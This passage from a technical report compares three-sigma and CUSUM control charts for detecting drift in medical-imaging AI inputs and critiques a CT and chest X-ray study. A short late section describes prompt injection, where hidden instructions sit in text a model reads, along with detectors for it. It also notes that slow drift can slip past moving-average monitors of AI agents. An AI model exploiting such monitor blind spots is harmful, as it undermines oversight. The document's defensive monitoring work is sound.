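The formula $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ assumes independent scores, but images from one patient or one scanner tend to resemble each other. If a batch consists of groups of $m$ images, and any two scores in the same group have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\sigma_{\bar x}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the day's 100 images come from 25 patients with four images each, and $\rho=0.5$. The standard deviation of the batch mean is then 1.6 times what the simple formula predicts. Three-sigma limits based on that formula are actually at 1.9 sigma, and false alarms come about every 17 days instead of every 370.

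A weak influence on the whole batch can do even more harm. The scanner in use or the technician on duty might give the scores of any two images from the same day a correlation of 0.02. With 100 images, this increases the standard deviation of the daily mean by a factor of 1.7. Collecting more images hardly helps, because the shared variation does not average out, and the standard deviation of the mean can't fall below $\sqrt{0.02}$, or 0.14 sigma of a single score. A service with 10,000 inputs per batch would calculate a standard deviation of 0.01 sigma from the simple formula, and 83% of its ordinary batches would fall outside the three-sigma limits.

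Sigma should therefore be estimated from past batch means, whose variation includes these influences. One estimate is their standard deviation. Another is the average absolute difference between successive batch means, divided by 1.128, which is less sensitive to an unnoticed change during the baseline period. If the mean rose by three sigma halfway through a 60-day baseline, the standard deviation of the 60 daily means would be 80% too high. The second estimate would be only about 3% too high, because only one of the 59 differences includes the rise. However, the second estimate is too low if successive batch means are positively correlated.

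For batches of unequal size, Anhøj and colleagues turn each difference into an estimate of the spread of a single observation,

$$\hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{|\bar x_i-\bar x_{i-1}|}{\sqrt{1/n_i+1/n_{i-1}}},$$

average these estimates, and divide the result by $\sqrt{n_i}$ to get sigma for batch $i$. This includes the variation between batches, but treats all of it as if it shrank in larger batches. In the example with a correlation of 0.02, the limits for a Sunday with 25 images would be twice as wide as those for a day with 100, although the Sunday mean varies only 1.4 times as much. If batch sizes differ a lot, estimating the two sources of variation separately is more accurate.

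Anhøj and colleagues recommend drawing both kinds of limits where single observations are available, because a disagreement between them is informative. If many daily means lie outside the limits based on $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but inside those based on past batch means, something that affects whole days is adding variation and may be worth removing. They also cite Janis's warning that fixed differences between groups, such as a regular gap between weekdays and weekends, can inflate the limits and hide real changes.

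With the more realistic sigma, a shift of 0.3 sigma of a single score in the same example is 1.7 sigma of the batch mean instead of 3. The three-sigma rule then takes about ten days to detect the shift, and a CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ takes about five days. The two days calculated above assumed independent scores.

### A rising share of unsuitable images

In the earlier hospital example, the share of unsuitable images rises from 0.5% to 4%. If each unsuitable image scores 10 sigma out, the average moves by 0.35 sigma of a single score. That shift is 3.5 sigma of the daily mean, so on a chart of daily means even the three-sigma rule raises an alarm within a day or two.

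The comparison between the rules is closer when the unsuitable images are less extreme. If they lie 5 sigma out, the daily mean rises by

$$(0.04-0.005)\times5=0.175$$

sigma of a single score, or 1.75 sigma of the batch mean. Each day's mean then has a 10.6% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the three-sigma rule needs 9 to 10 days on average. The CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ needs about 5.

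These figures ignore the variation that the unsuitable images add to the daily mean, as there may be two of them one day and seven another. Before the rise, the standard deviation of the daily mean is 0.106 times that of an ordinary score rather than 0.1 times, and afterwards it is 0.14 times. With this variation included, the three-sigma rule needs only 6 to 7 days to detect the rise, because the extra variation often pushes a daily mean over the limit. The CUSUM chart still needs about 5. When sigma is taken from past batch means, the CUSUM chart's advantage is therefore smaller than the simple calculation suggests, though the three-sigma rule's delay is also less predictable.

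The rise also shows in the spread of each day's scores. Their standard deviation grows from 1.06 to 1.40 ordinary sigmas, an increase of about three times its normal day-to-day variation. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend monitoring the mean and the variability separately. Here, a chart of the daily standard deviation would react sooner than either chart of the mean.

### Counting flags instead of averaging scores

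The mean is an inefficient way to detect more unsuitable images, because it includes the random variation of the 96 or more ordinary ones. An alternative is to judge each image separately, count the flags in each batch and chart the count. A p-chart does this with the share of flagged inputs. If $\bar p$ is the usual share, its limits are

$$\bar p\pm3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

How well this works depends on the rule that produces the flags. Its sensitivity is the share of unsuitable images it flags, and its specificity is the share of ordinary images it leaves alone. A sensitivity of 0.98 is about what the three-sigma rule achieves for images that lie 5 sigma out. With a specificity of 0.99, the expected number of flags per day before the rise is

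$$100\,(0.005\times0.98+0.995\times0.01)\approx1.5,$$

and after the rise it is 4.9. With a specificity of 0.88, the rule produces about twelve false flags a day, and the total goes from 12.4 to 15.4. The second increase is nearly as large as the first, but the number of false flags varies so much from day to day that it is hard to see.

| Specificity of the flags | Flags per day before | Flags per day after | Increase, in sigma of the daily count | Flags needed for an alarm | Days between false alarms | Average delay in days |
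|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 6 | 257 | 2.8 |
| 0.88 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 23 | 416 | 33 |

Poor specificity makes the delay about twelve times as long. A CUSUM chart of the counts shortens the delay from 33 days to about 12, which is still slower than plotting the mean score. Both levels of specificity are realistic, since Zamzmi and colleagues measured values from about 0.85 to 0.99 with their better detectors, depending on the kind of image.

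The run lengths in the table come from the binomial distribution, which is exact for a count of independent yes-or-no events. The formula for the limits uses a normal approximation, which works badly for small counts. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* advises taking the limits from the binomial distribution when fewer than five events are expected per batch. With 1.5 expected flags, the formula puts the upper limit at 5.1, so six flags raise an alarm. Such false alarms occur on 0.39% of days, almost three times the 0.135% expected at three sigma. Requiring seven flags extends the time between false alarms from 257 days to about 1,300 and increases the average delay from 2.8 days to 4.6. This delay is about the same as that of the CUSUM chart of the means, which raises far more false alarms.

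Counts can also vary more than the binomial formula predicts, for example if one misfiled knee examination produces four flags at once. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a correction by Laney, who warned that the usual limits can be far too narrow when samples are very large. The analyst standardises each day's share of flags with the binomial formula, then estimates the standard deviation of the standardised values from the differences between successive days. If it is 1.5 instead of 1, the limits become 50% wider.

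A count CUSUM doesn't need batches at all. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, updated such a chart after every birth at a hospital in Bristol to monitor low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition. With $p$ for the usual rate and $R$ for the increase in the odds to be detected, each case changes the sum by

$$\log\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ if the event happens, and by }\ \log\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

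Like the upper sum described earlier, this sum never falls below zero. For the hospital with a specificity of 0.99, $p$ is 0.0149 and $R$ is 3.4. Each flag adds 1.19 and each unflagged image subtracts 0.035, so about 34 unflagged images cancel one flag. After the rise, the sum gains 2.5 a day on average. If one false alarm per 37,000 images is acceptable, an approximation of the same form as Siegmund's gives a delay of around 220 images.

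Smaller increases in rare events take much longer to detect. Among first-time mothers, the usual rate of low Apgar scores was 0.60%, and the chart was set to detect a 50% rise in the odds. In simulations by Sibanda and Sibanda, detecting that rise took 710 births on average, and a false alarm came every 1,730 births. In the data for 2005, the chart raised an alarm at the 755th birth, after seven low scores.

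Comparing the number of flags with the daily mean can also help identify what has changed. A shift of 0.175 sigma in every score moves the daily mean by the same amount as the extra unsuitable images do. But with the three-sigma rule and normally distributed scores, the shift raises the number of flags only from 0.76 to 0.80 a day, while the extra images raise it to 4.2. An alarm on the chart of means without an increase in flags therefore suggests a slight change in many images.

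### Whether to batch at all

In *A New Perspective on the Fundamental Concept of Rational Subgroups* (2006), Reynolds and Stoumbos compared how well charts of single and grouped observations detect lasting and short-lived changes in the mean and the spread, keeping the number of observations per hour fixed. CUSUM or EWMA charts of single observations performed best overall. Shewhart charts did better with groups, but even the best Shewhart charts did not match the CUSUM and EWMA charts.

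The following calculation for changes in the mean shows why. All four charts give one false signal per 37,000 images, and each CUSUM chart has an allowance of half the shift. The scores are independent, and the shift begins with the first image of a batch.

| Lasting shift, in sigma of a single score | Shewhart rule, single images | Shewhart rule, means of 100 | CUSUM chart, single images | CUSUM chart, means of 100 |
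|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34,000 images | 4,400 | 990 | 990 |
| 0.3 | 19,000 | 200 | 160 | 170 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 100 | 19 | 100 |

The Shewhart rule uses only the current point, so it can combine evidence from different images only if they are batched. The CUSUM chart accumulates evidence from point to point, with or without batching. Averaging doesn't delay its detection of a 0.1 sigma shift, which takes several days either way. For a one sigma shift, a CUSUM chart of single scores would raise an alarm after 19 images, but a chart of daily means can't do so until the day is over.

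Daily means can also miss a fault that lasts only part of a day. *What is a subgroup?*, a guide from the statistics software company Minitab, warns that changes within a day may average out if the whole day forms one group. Suppose a scanner fault raises ten consecutive scores by 2 sigma before someone corrects it. The daily mean rises by two of its own standard deviations, so the three-sigma rule has a 16% chance of catching the fault. The CUSUM chart of single images, tuned to a one-sigma shift, would catch it more than 95% of the time.

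Work by Yang and by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (Ajadi and Zwetsloot, 2019), favours small groups over single observations, with two or three per group for CUSUM charts and three or four for Shewhart charts. In Ajadi and Zwetsloot's own simulations, which monitored the spread of several measurements at once, charts of individual observations detected lasting changes fastest. For those who do group, Ajadi and Zwetsloot recommend overlapping batches, such as the latest 100 images after each new arrival. This avoids the wait until the end of the day, but successive means share 99 of their 100 scores, so the limits have to be calculated to account for the overlap.

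For image scores, some delay is worth accepting because a CUSUM chart of single scores is vulnerable to long tails and to several images of one patient arriving together. A daily mean smooths out the tails. If a patient's images all arrive on the same day, their similarity only increases the sigma of the batch mean, which can be estimated from past batches. Zwetsloot and colleagues likewise say that aggregation can remove noise and reduce correlation over time, but they warn that too much aggregation loses information.

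They also advise choosing groups so that a special cause makes the groups differ from one another, rather than adding variation within each group. Suppose the hospital has four scanners that each take 25 images a day, and one of them starts to produce scores 0.6 sigma higher. The mean of all 100 images rises by 0.15 sigma of a single score, which is 1.5 sigma of the batch mean, and the three-sigma rule takes 15 days on average to detect it. If each scanner has its own chart, the faulty scanner's daily mean shifts by three sigma of that mean. Four charts would together give four times as many false alarms as one, but widening their limits to 3.4 sigma prevents this and still detects the fault in three days on average.

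## Experiments on CT and chest X-ray streams

The delays given so far come mostly from formulas and simulated numbers. Scores computed from real images are less regular, so the two rules also need testing on them. The most direct test is the study by Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration. They concluded that the three-sigma rule works well for single images and that the CUSUM chart is better at detecting drift in batches. Theory supports that conclusion, but their experiment adds less evidence for it than it seems to.

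### How the experiment worked

In the first of three tasks, the ordinary images were axial CT slices, which show the body in horizontal cross-section, and the unsuitable ones were coronal and sagittal slices, which cut it vertically. Many CT models are designed for axial slices, so a slice in another orientation can cause errors. In the second task, the ordinary images were adults' chest X-rays, and the unsuitable ones were CT, MRI and ultrasound images and X-rays of bones. The third task used children's chest X-rays as the unsuitable images.

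Zamzmi and colleagues extracted features with three networks. The first, an autoencoder, learned without labels to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The second learned to sort images into two labelled classes. The third used the same labels for contrastive learning, which trained it to give similar features to images with the same label and dissimilar features to images with different labels.

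The CT labels indicated which slices were axial, so the networks trained on them had seen examples of the images they would have to detect. The chest X-ray labels indicated only whether the image showed signs of disease, and the networks trained on them had never seen an unsuitable image. This is closer to what a hospital faces, since nobody can collect examples of every possible mistake in advance.

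Zamzmi and colleagues set the limits for single images at three standard deviations above and below the mean score of the training images. To simulate a stream, they drew 100 images a day for 60 days and averaged each day's cosine similarities. In the first 30 days, up to 1% of the images were unsuitable. From day 31, this rose to 3–5% for CT and 2–4% for chest X-rays. They applied both charts to the same daily means.

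### Results for single images

The table shows how well the three-sigma rule separated unsuitable images from ordinary ones.

| Unsuitable images | Features | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices in the wrong orientation | Autoencoder | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| CT slices in the wrong orientation | Contrastive network | 0.985 | 0.884 |
| Images other than chest X-rays | Autoencoder | 0.912 | 0.944 |
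| Images other than chest X-rays | Two-class network | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Children's chest X-rays | Network trained on disease labels | 0.854 | 0.851 |

With the autoencoder, the rule flagged 1.4% of the unsuitable CT slices and 1.1% of the ordinary ones, which is hardly better than chance. The same rule flagged nearly all the unsuitable slices when applied to the contrastive features. In this task, the choice of features mattered far more than any choice of control chart could.

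Zamzmi and colleagues also tested deep one-class classification, which trains a network to map ordinary images into a small region and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. On CT slices, it had a sensitivity of 0.872 and a specificity of 0.924. It missed more unsuitable slices than the three-sigma rule but wrongly flagged fewer suitable ones, so neither method is clearly better. Unlike the contrastive network, the one-class network was trained without examples of unsuitable slices.

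With a specificity of 0.884, the rule flagged 11.6% of ordinary CT slices, 43 times the 0.27% expected for normally distributed scores. In a stream of 100 slices a day, of which 0.5% are unsuitable, that gives 11 or 12 false flags a day and one correct flag every two days, so about one flag in 24 is correct. The chest X-ray detector is much more usable because it flags only 0.9% of ordinary images. In a similar stream, it would raise about one false flag a day, and roughly a third of its flags would be correct.

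Zamzmi and colleagues call a normal distribution a reasonable assumption for most applications with large samples, but their CT specificity shows that it gives the wrong false-flag rate for single scores. Skewed scores or limits based on training images could explain the error. Percentile limits from held-out images would correct both problems but reduce sensitivity somewhat.

The CT figures are uncertain. For the contrastive features, the published table gives a sensitivity of 0.985 and a specificity of 0.884, but the accompanying text and the preprint give 0.980 and 0.848. The text also gives an accuracy of 0.913. Judging by the other detectors' results, about half the test slices were unsuitable, so accuracy should be close to the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average is 0.935 for the table's figures and 0.914 for the text's. The lower specificity is therefore more likely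 to be right, and the rule probably flagged about 15% of ordinary slices.

In another test, the limits came from chest X-rays collected by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the new images came from a Spanish hospital. The rule flagged 85.2% of the Spanish images and 17.4% of the NIH images. Zamzmi and colleagues present this as detecting a subtle drift between datasets. But if the images changed this much at a hospital taking 100 X-rays a day, flags would jump from about 17 a day to 85, and staff would notice within hours without a CUSUM chart. The rule would also be almost useless for checking single images there, because nearly every flagged image would be a proper chest X-ray.

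### Results for the simulated streams

In the CT stream, the CUSUM chart signalled two days after the change. The three-sigma rule signalled on day 34, and most later daily means came close to the lower limit without crossing it. In the chest X-ray stream, the CUSUM chart with an allowance of 0.5 signalled on day 31, the first day of the change. The daily means on the three-sigma chart fell below the baseline mean and approached the limit.

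In the paediatric test, the CUSUM chart quickly detected a rise in the share of children's X-rays to 3–5%, but it also gave false alarms before the rise. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the children's ages ranged from infancy to 18, so some of their images resembled those of adults. That would explain a weak signal after the rise, but not alarms before it. A more likely cause is that the adults' scores did not match the baseline, since the rule flagged 15% of adult images in the single-image test.

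The preprint, which Zamzmi and colleagues posted seven months earlier, gives different figures for several of these results.

| Result | Published version | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma rule, CT stream | Day 34 | Day 37 |
| Later daily means, CT stream | Mostly close to the limit | Well within the limits |
| CUSUM chart, CT stream | Two days after the change | Two days after the change |
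| CUSUM chart, chest X-ray stream, allowance 0.5 | No delay | One day in the text, two in the appendix |
| Sensitivity and specificity, children's X-rays | 0.854 and 0.851 | 0.894 and 0.891 |

Day 34 is three days after the change, so the CUSUM chart's lead in the published CT stream is only about one day, compared with about four days in the preprint. Each figure comes from a single simulated stream, and the difference between them gives an idea of how much such a result can vary.

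### Testing the argument for two rules

Zamzmi and colleagues argue that the three-sigma rule has high sensitivity and specificity on single images but does poorly on daily means, because averaging obscures unusual scores. They argue that the CUSUM chart does better on daily means because it accumulates small deviations.

The first step holds for the chest X-ray detector and, though with many false flags, for the CT detector. But the experiment did not include a CUSUM chart on single images, so it cannot show that the three-sigma rule is better for them. That part of the conclusion depends on theory, which supports it.

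The second step is true, since averaging does hide a single unusual image, but it cannot explain the result because both charts plotted the same averages. The difference comes from the CUSUM chart adding up successive days and from the settings chosen for each chart.

Those settings were not comparable. Feng and colleagues describe a well-designed control chart as one that keeps false alarms below a set rate and then minimises the detection delay. By that standard, both rules should have the same false-alarm rate before their delays are compared. According to the captions in their preprint, Zamzmi and colleagues used an allowance of 0.10 for CT and 0.50 for chest X-rays. They describe a threshold of 4 sigma as common. The table shows the delays from the preprint's appendix, counted from day 31, and the time between false alarms, calculated with Siegmund's approximation for a threshold of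 4.

| Allowance, in sigma of the daily mean | Delay for CT, in days | Delay for chest X-rays, in days | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 39 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 168 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 1,030 |

The three-sigma rule gives a false signal every 370 days on average, so the design of the CT chart with an allowance of 0.10 permitted about 19 times as many false signals. With an allowance of 0.50, the delay for CT was four days, which would put the alarm on day 35. That is one day later than the three-sigma signal in the published stream, although the two results may come from different simulation runs.

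The delays for CT suggest that the daily mean moved by roughly 1.5 to 2 sigma. The three-sigma rule takes 6 to 15 days on average to detect a shift of that size. A CUSUM chart with an allowance of 0.10 takes 8 to 10 days if its threshold is raised to about 13.5, which matches the three-sigma rule's false-alarm rate. The CUSUM chart in the CT experiment was therefore fast largely because its threshold was low. With an allowance of 0.50 and a threshold of 4.77, a CUSUM chart takes four or five days at the same false-alarm rate. CUSUM is therefore probably the better method for this shift, but with different settings from those in the experiment.

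Zamzmi and colleagues report no false alarms before the change for any of the four allowances. With an allowance of 0.10, going thirty days without a false alarm would take some luck. For any allowance, a run of thirty such days is weak evidence about the true rate, because a chart that averages one false alarm every ten days would still go thirty days without one about 4% of the time.

These figures assume that sigma is the standard deviation of the daily mean, but the text is unclear on this. As the previous section noted, its description also applies the limits for single images to daily batches. If the charts used the sigma of single scores, a shift of 1.5 of those units would equal 15 sigma of the daily mean. With correct limits, the three-sigma rule would have signalled on the first day, and the CUSUM chart could not have signalled earlier. A shift that large would require an unsuitable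 slice to lie at least 40 sigma from the ordinary mean, which is possible with contrastive features because they place the training images close together.

The chest X-ray result is also hard to explain if both charts used the same sigma. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a CUSUM chart whose lower sum starts at zero signals on the first day only if the daily mean is at least 4.5 sigma below the baseline, which the three-sigma rule would also have caught. For the CUSUM chart alone to signal, its lower sum must already have been above 1.5 on day 30. That happens on about one day in eight under normal conditions, so chance may have contributed to the alarm, unless the two charts used different sigmas or the CUSUM threshold was lower.

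The published formulas also contain an error. The lower sum can never rise above zero, but the alarm condition requires it to exceed a positive threshold. As written, the chart could never respond to a fall in cosine similarity, which is the change it was meant to detect. The plots show thresholds on both sides of zero, which suggests that the error is in the text and not in the program.

The experiment also doesn't test gradual drift. Zamzmi and colleagues recommend the CUSUM chart for small, gradual changes, but in their simulations the share of unsuitable images jumped from one day to the next. The source they cite for this advantage, by some of the same researchers, also includes only simulations of sudden changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, likewise describes the CUSUM chart as effective for subtle, gradual changes. The evidence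 for gradual change is still the run lengths for ramps, which show a smaller advantage for the chart than those for small steps.

Run rules could have narrowed the gap. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that a rule requiring two of three successive points beyond 2 sigma would probably have caught the chest X-ray drift. They also mention a rule of seven successive points on one side of the mean, but they tested neither. Such rules would also have needed limits that matched the CUSUM chart's false-alarm rate.

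The paper also claims that its thresholds adjust to real-time data and so remain valid as the inputs change, but the method it describes takes the mean and standard deviation from the training images and keeps them fixed. A fixed baseline is an advantage for detecting drift.

Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the order of the images, did not know which CT slices came from the same patient, and did not study what a hospital should do after an alarm. They say they wanted to provide a proof of concept and plan to use data from several hospitals with real dates. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the streams were artificial, but a weaker one to the unequal false-alarm rates, because a simulation can easily be repeated thousands of times with thresholds set to make those rates equal.

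### Repeated simulations of a CUSUM chart

In a companion study, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM charts to a model's performance instead of its inputs. They measured the detection delay and the time between false alarms, usually over 1,000 simulation runs.

In one simulation by Prathapan and colleagues, daily performance values dropped from 0.86 to 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.6 sigma. With an allowance of 0.6 and a threshold of 4, the CUSUM chart took an average of 26.5 days to detect the drop and gave a false alarm every 404 days on average. A Shewhart rule with the same false-alarm rate would need about 130 days to detect the drop. Raising the CUSUM allowance to 1, which is larger than the shift, increased the average delay to 184 days.

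The researchers also used real mammograms from 12,800 patients without cancer. After 60 simulated days, they applied a noise filter to the images, as a clinic might after a software update. The cancer-detection model's specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876, which was an improvement but still a change in the model's behaviour. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the CUSUM chart detected the change after 3.1 days on average, with 285 days between false alarms. The normal-distribution formula gives a detection time of about 11 days for a Shewhart rule with the same false-alarm rate.

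The time between false alarms did not always follow theory. When the chart plotted the AUROC of a small classifier, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lengthened this time only from 468 to 474 days, whereas the same increase tripled it for the simulated normal values. A hospital should therefore check the false-alarm rate on its own data rather than rely on a formula.

A chart of specificity needs labels, because specificity can be calculated only for patients known to be free of the disease. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, avoid this by plotting the share of cases that the model calls negative. Their CUSUM chart detected an abrupt shift of 1.5 sigma in this share within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. A Shewhart rule with the same false-alarm rate would take about 13 days. They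 also found that the CUSUM chart can tolerate non-normal data when it is set to detect small shifts.

### Drift detection without a CUSUM chart

*VMLC* (Mascha, 2023) describes a factory system that uses simple thresholds to detect both anomalies and drift. A camera photographs laser welds on a production line of the lighting manufacturer Osram, and a neural network classifies each weld as sound or not. An autoencoder scores each image by its reconstruction error. The system rejects any image whose score is above the 97th percentile of the training scores and sends it to an expert. To detect drift, it plots the mean score of each batch of 50 images and signals when a mean is more than three sigma above the expected value, where sigma is the standard deviation of the batch means.

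Mascha shifted and rotated the images by random amounts at random times, and each signal triggered a repair that reset the distortion to zero. The classifier's accuracy averaged 0.962 with four of these repairs, compared with 0.849 with four repairs at fixed intervals and 0.635 with none. Repairing after every batch took 147 repairs and raised the average only to 0.965. On images from a second camera, about 97% of the rejected images appear to have been truly unfamiliar, compared with 67% for handwritten digits.

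This result shows that the three-sigma rule on batch means can control drift well when its limits are in the right units and the drift soon becomes large. The system has run on the production line for more than a year. But Mascha did not measure detection delays or try a CUSUM chart, so a chart with memory might have signaled the need for repairs earlier or caught smaller distortions.

Hospital data with real dates are harder to work with. Kore and colleagues looked for drift in Canadian X-rays from the first wave of COVID-19, using a statistical test for any difference between distributions rather than a three-sigma rule or CUSUM chart. They compared samples of 500 images from two periods at least 30 days apart. The test detected the wave late, and then detected its end as well. This is expected because both periods moved forward in time, so once the reference period included the wave, a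 return to normal looked like a change.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drifts by adding patients of a particular kind. Their test detected a 40% increase in the share of men with 4,000 images per sample, but with 500 it missed even a large increase. A hospital with 100 images a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. The test detected drift after the addition of 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% more patients over 65. These tests check for any change in many features at once, whereas a CUSUM chart of one score checks for a shift in one direction. The chart can therefore detect drift with fewer images, but only if the drift affects that score.

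The British study *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) applied an outlier rule and CUSUM charts to different quantities from the same hospital's X-rays. It flagged single images by their squared Mahalanobis distance, and used CUSUM charts to monitor how often two commercial AI products reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The outlier rule flagged 78 of 898 images, most often because of poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. Readers can infer little about the hospital from the 8.7% flag rate, because the study set the limit near the 90th percentile of the same images.

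The CUSUM charts signaled for three findings with one product and one finding with the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance because they ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts. They sampled the images from past records to represent certain groups of patients, so the images were not the hospital's full stream either. The study shows that a hospital can run both kinds of monitoring together, but not which kind detects drift sooner.

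*A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* plots the distance between the distributions of old and new cough recordings. It modifies the CUSUM chart to add up relative differences between successive distances. This weakens the chart's main advantage, because after a lasting step in the distance, only the first difference is large and later ones are close to zero, so the sum stops growing.

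### Prompts and conversations with language models

Researchers have also begun to use similar scores to monitor the stream of prompts that language models receive. In this research, "drift" often refers to a single prompt. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The method turns a prompt into a list of numbers and measures the cosine distance between a manipulated prompt and its clean counterpart, so in this report's terms it detects single anomalies rather than drift.

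*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that also compares each prompt with fixed thresholds, which the developers set using 100 artificial prompts. It does not accumulate evidence from one prompt to the next. If users mark a flag as false, the flagged prompt joins the examples of normal use, so the baseline changes. The developers test each proposed set of examples against the original set, which offers some protection against slow drift becoming part of the baseline.

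The monitor in *HoloAegis* (2026) keeps a fast and a slow moving average of a conversation's features across turns and raises an alert when the two averages point in sufficiently different directions. This works for a sudden change of subject, but a slow, steady drift may never trigger an alert because the slow average, which serves as the baseline, moves with it.

Any chart is also hard to use on short conversations. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM charts and four other drift detectors on 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track budgets or stocks. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. The decline began at once, so there was no normal period from which to estimate a baseline. Charts of the answers' consistency and similarity gave no reliable warning, because consistency fell much more slowly than accuracy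 and the answers became more similar to one another.

Şenol also simulated conversations in which accuracy started at 80% and dropped later, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detectors reliably caught the drop in a single conversation only if it was about 50 percentage points. Combining six conversations at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. Combining conversations helps for the same reason as averaging a day's images. None of the five detectors was a three-sigma rule, so we can't tell from this study how the two rules compare.

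### Comparisons at equal false-alarm rates

None of the image or prompt stream studies discussed here compares the three-sigma rule with the CUSUM chart at equal false-alarm rates. The closest comparison uses text written by a language model. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens (pieces of words) pass between the start of a false or unsupported statement and the alarm. Each detector's threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

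| Detector | Average delay, in tokens |
|---|---|
| CUSUM chart that assumes normally distributed features | 41 |
| Threshold on each token, simple linear score | 31 |
| Threshold on each token, better non-linear score | 18 |
| Recurrent network that accumulates evidence | 11–13 |

The CUSUM chart was the slowest detector because its assumptions about the 33 features were wrong, so the scores it added up were poor evidence of a change. The fastest detector was a neural network that carries information from token to token. Itkin interprets this network as a CUSUM chart with a learned score, but most of its advantage over the linear threshold came from the better score, and only about a quarter came from accumulation.

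Every detector missed more than two thirds of the false statements, and these delays count only the ones it caught. Including the misses raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The statements were also short, about 11 tokens on average, so a chart had little time to accumulate evidence. A new scanner changes every image for years, which suits a CUSUM chart much better. The thresholds on single tokens were applied to each value separately, as three-sigma limits are, but they were not three-sigma limits.

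Outside machine learning, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares Shewhart and CUSUM charts on real records of escalator faults and repairs. Both charts were set to the same false-alarm rate, with an average run length of 50 under normal conditions. The Shewhart chart gave no signal. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM chart, which adapts its settings to the data, had risen high enough to signal even at an average run length of about 3,000. This is only one data set, and nobody knows for certain whether or when the escalators changed, but the result matches what theory predicts for a small, lasting shift.

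## Running both rules together

The three-sigma rule is slow to detect small shifts and the CUSUM chart handles single extreme values badly, so it makes sense to use both. Clinical chemists worked out how to do this in the 1970s. Their laboratories regularly measure a control solution of known concentration and plot the result on a Shewhart chart to check that the equipment still works before relying on patients' results.

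### One chart with two rules

Westgard, Groth and colleagues (1977), in *Combined Shewhart-Cusum Control Chart for Improved Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry*, added a CUSUM to the Shewhart chart. Their scheme signals when one measurement lies more than 3.09 sigma from the mean, or when a CUSUM with $k=1$ exceeds a threshold of 2.7 sigma. In their example, the control solution has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and five consecutive measurements are 89, 92, 92, 94 and 93. The lowest is only 2.2 sigma below the mean, so none is outside the limits. But the CUSUM adds up how far each measurement falls below 95, which is the mean minus the allowance of one sigma. These shortfalls of 6, 3, 3, 1 and 2 total 15, which exceeds the threshold of 13.5.

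In simulations, adding the CUSUM roughly doubled the chance of detecting a one-sigma shift, or a drift that reached one sigma by the end of a run, and slightly increased false signals. This comparison somewhat favours the combination, because any added rule produces more true and false signals. Each rule alone gives a false signal about every 500 measurements, so together they give one about every 250. A laboratory could get the same false-signal rate by narrowing the plain limits to 2.88 sigma, but would then need 33 measurements on average to detect a one-sigma shift. The combination needs about 15, so most of the improvement comes from the CUSUM rather than from accepting more false signals.

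Westgard and colleagues got their best results from a CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=5.1$, close to today's default. They recommended other settings because such a high threshold was unlikely to fit on the paper charts that laboratories already used.

In *Combined Shewhart-CUSUM Quality Control Schemes* (1982), Lucas found that the CUSUM quickly detects small shifts and the added Shewhart limits speed up the detection of large ones. The combined scheme performed about as well as the parabolic CUSUM, a more complicated chart that has to store several past values.

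SAS's *Combined Shewhart–Cusum Scheme* gives run lengths for a version that monitors only increases, with $k=0.5$, $h=3$ and a 3-sigma limit. On average, this version raises a false alarm every 111 values and detects a one-sigma shift after 6.3 values. Siegmund's approximation gives run lengths of about 119 and 6.4 for the CUSUM alone, so adding the limit barely speeds up the detection of small shifts.

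### How false alarms add up

If two rules signal independently, their false-alarm rates add. The CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ has a run length of 465 under normal conditions, and limits at 3.5 sigma have one of about 2,150. Together they give

$$\frac{1}{\text{ARL}}\approx\frac{1}{465}+\frac{1}{2150},\qquad \text{ARL}\approx 380.$$

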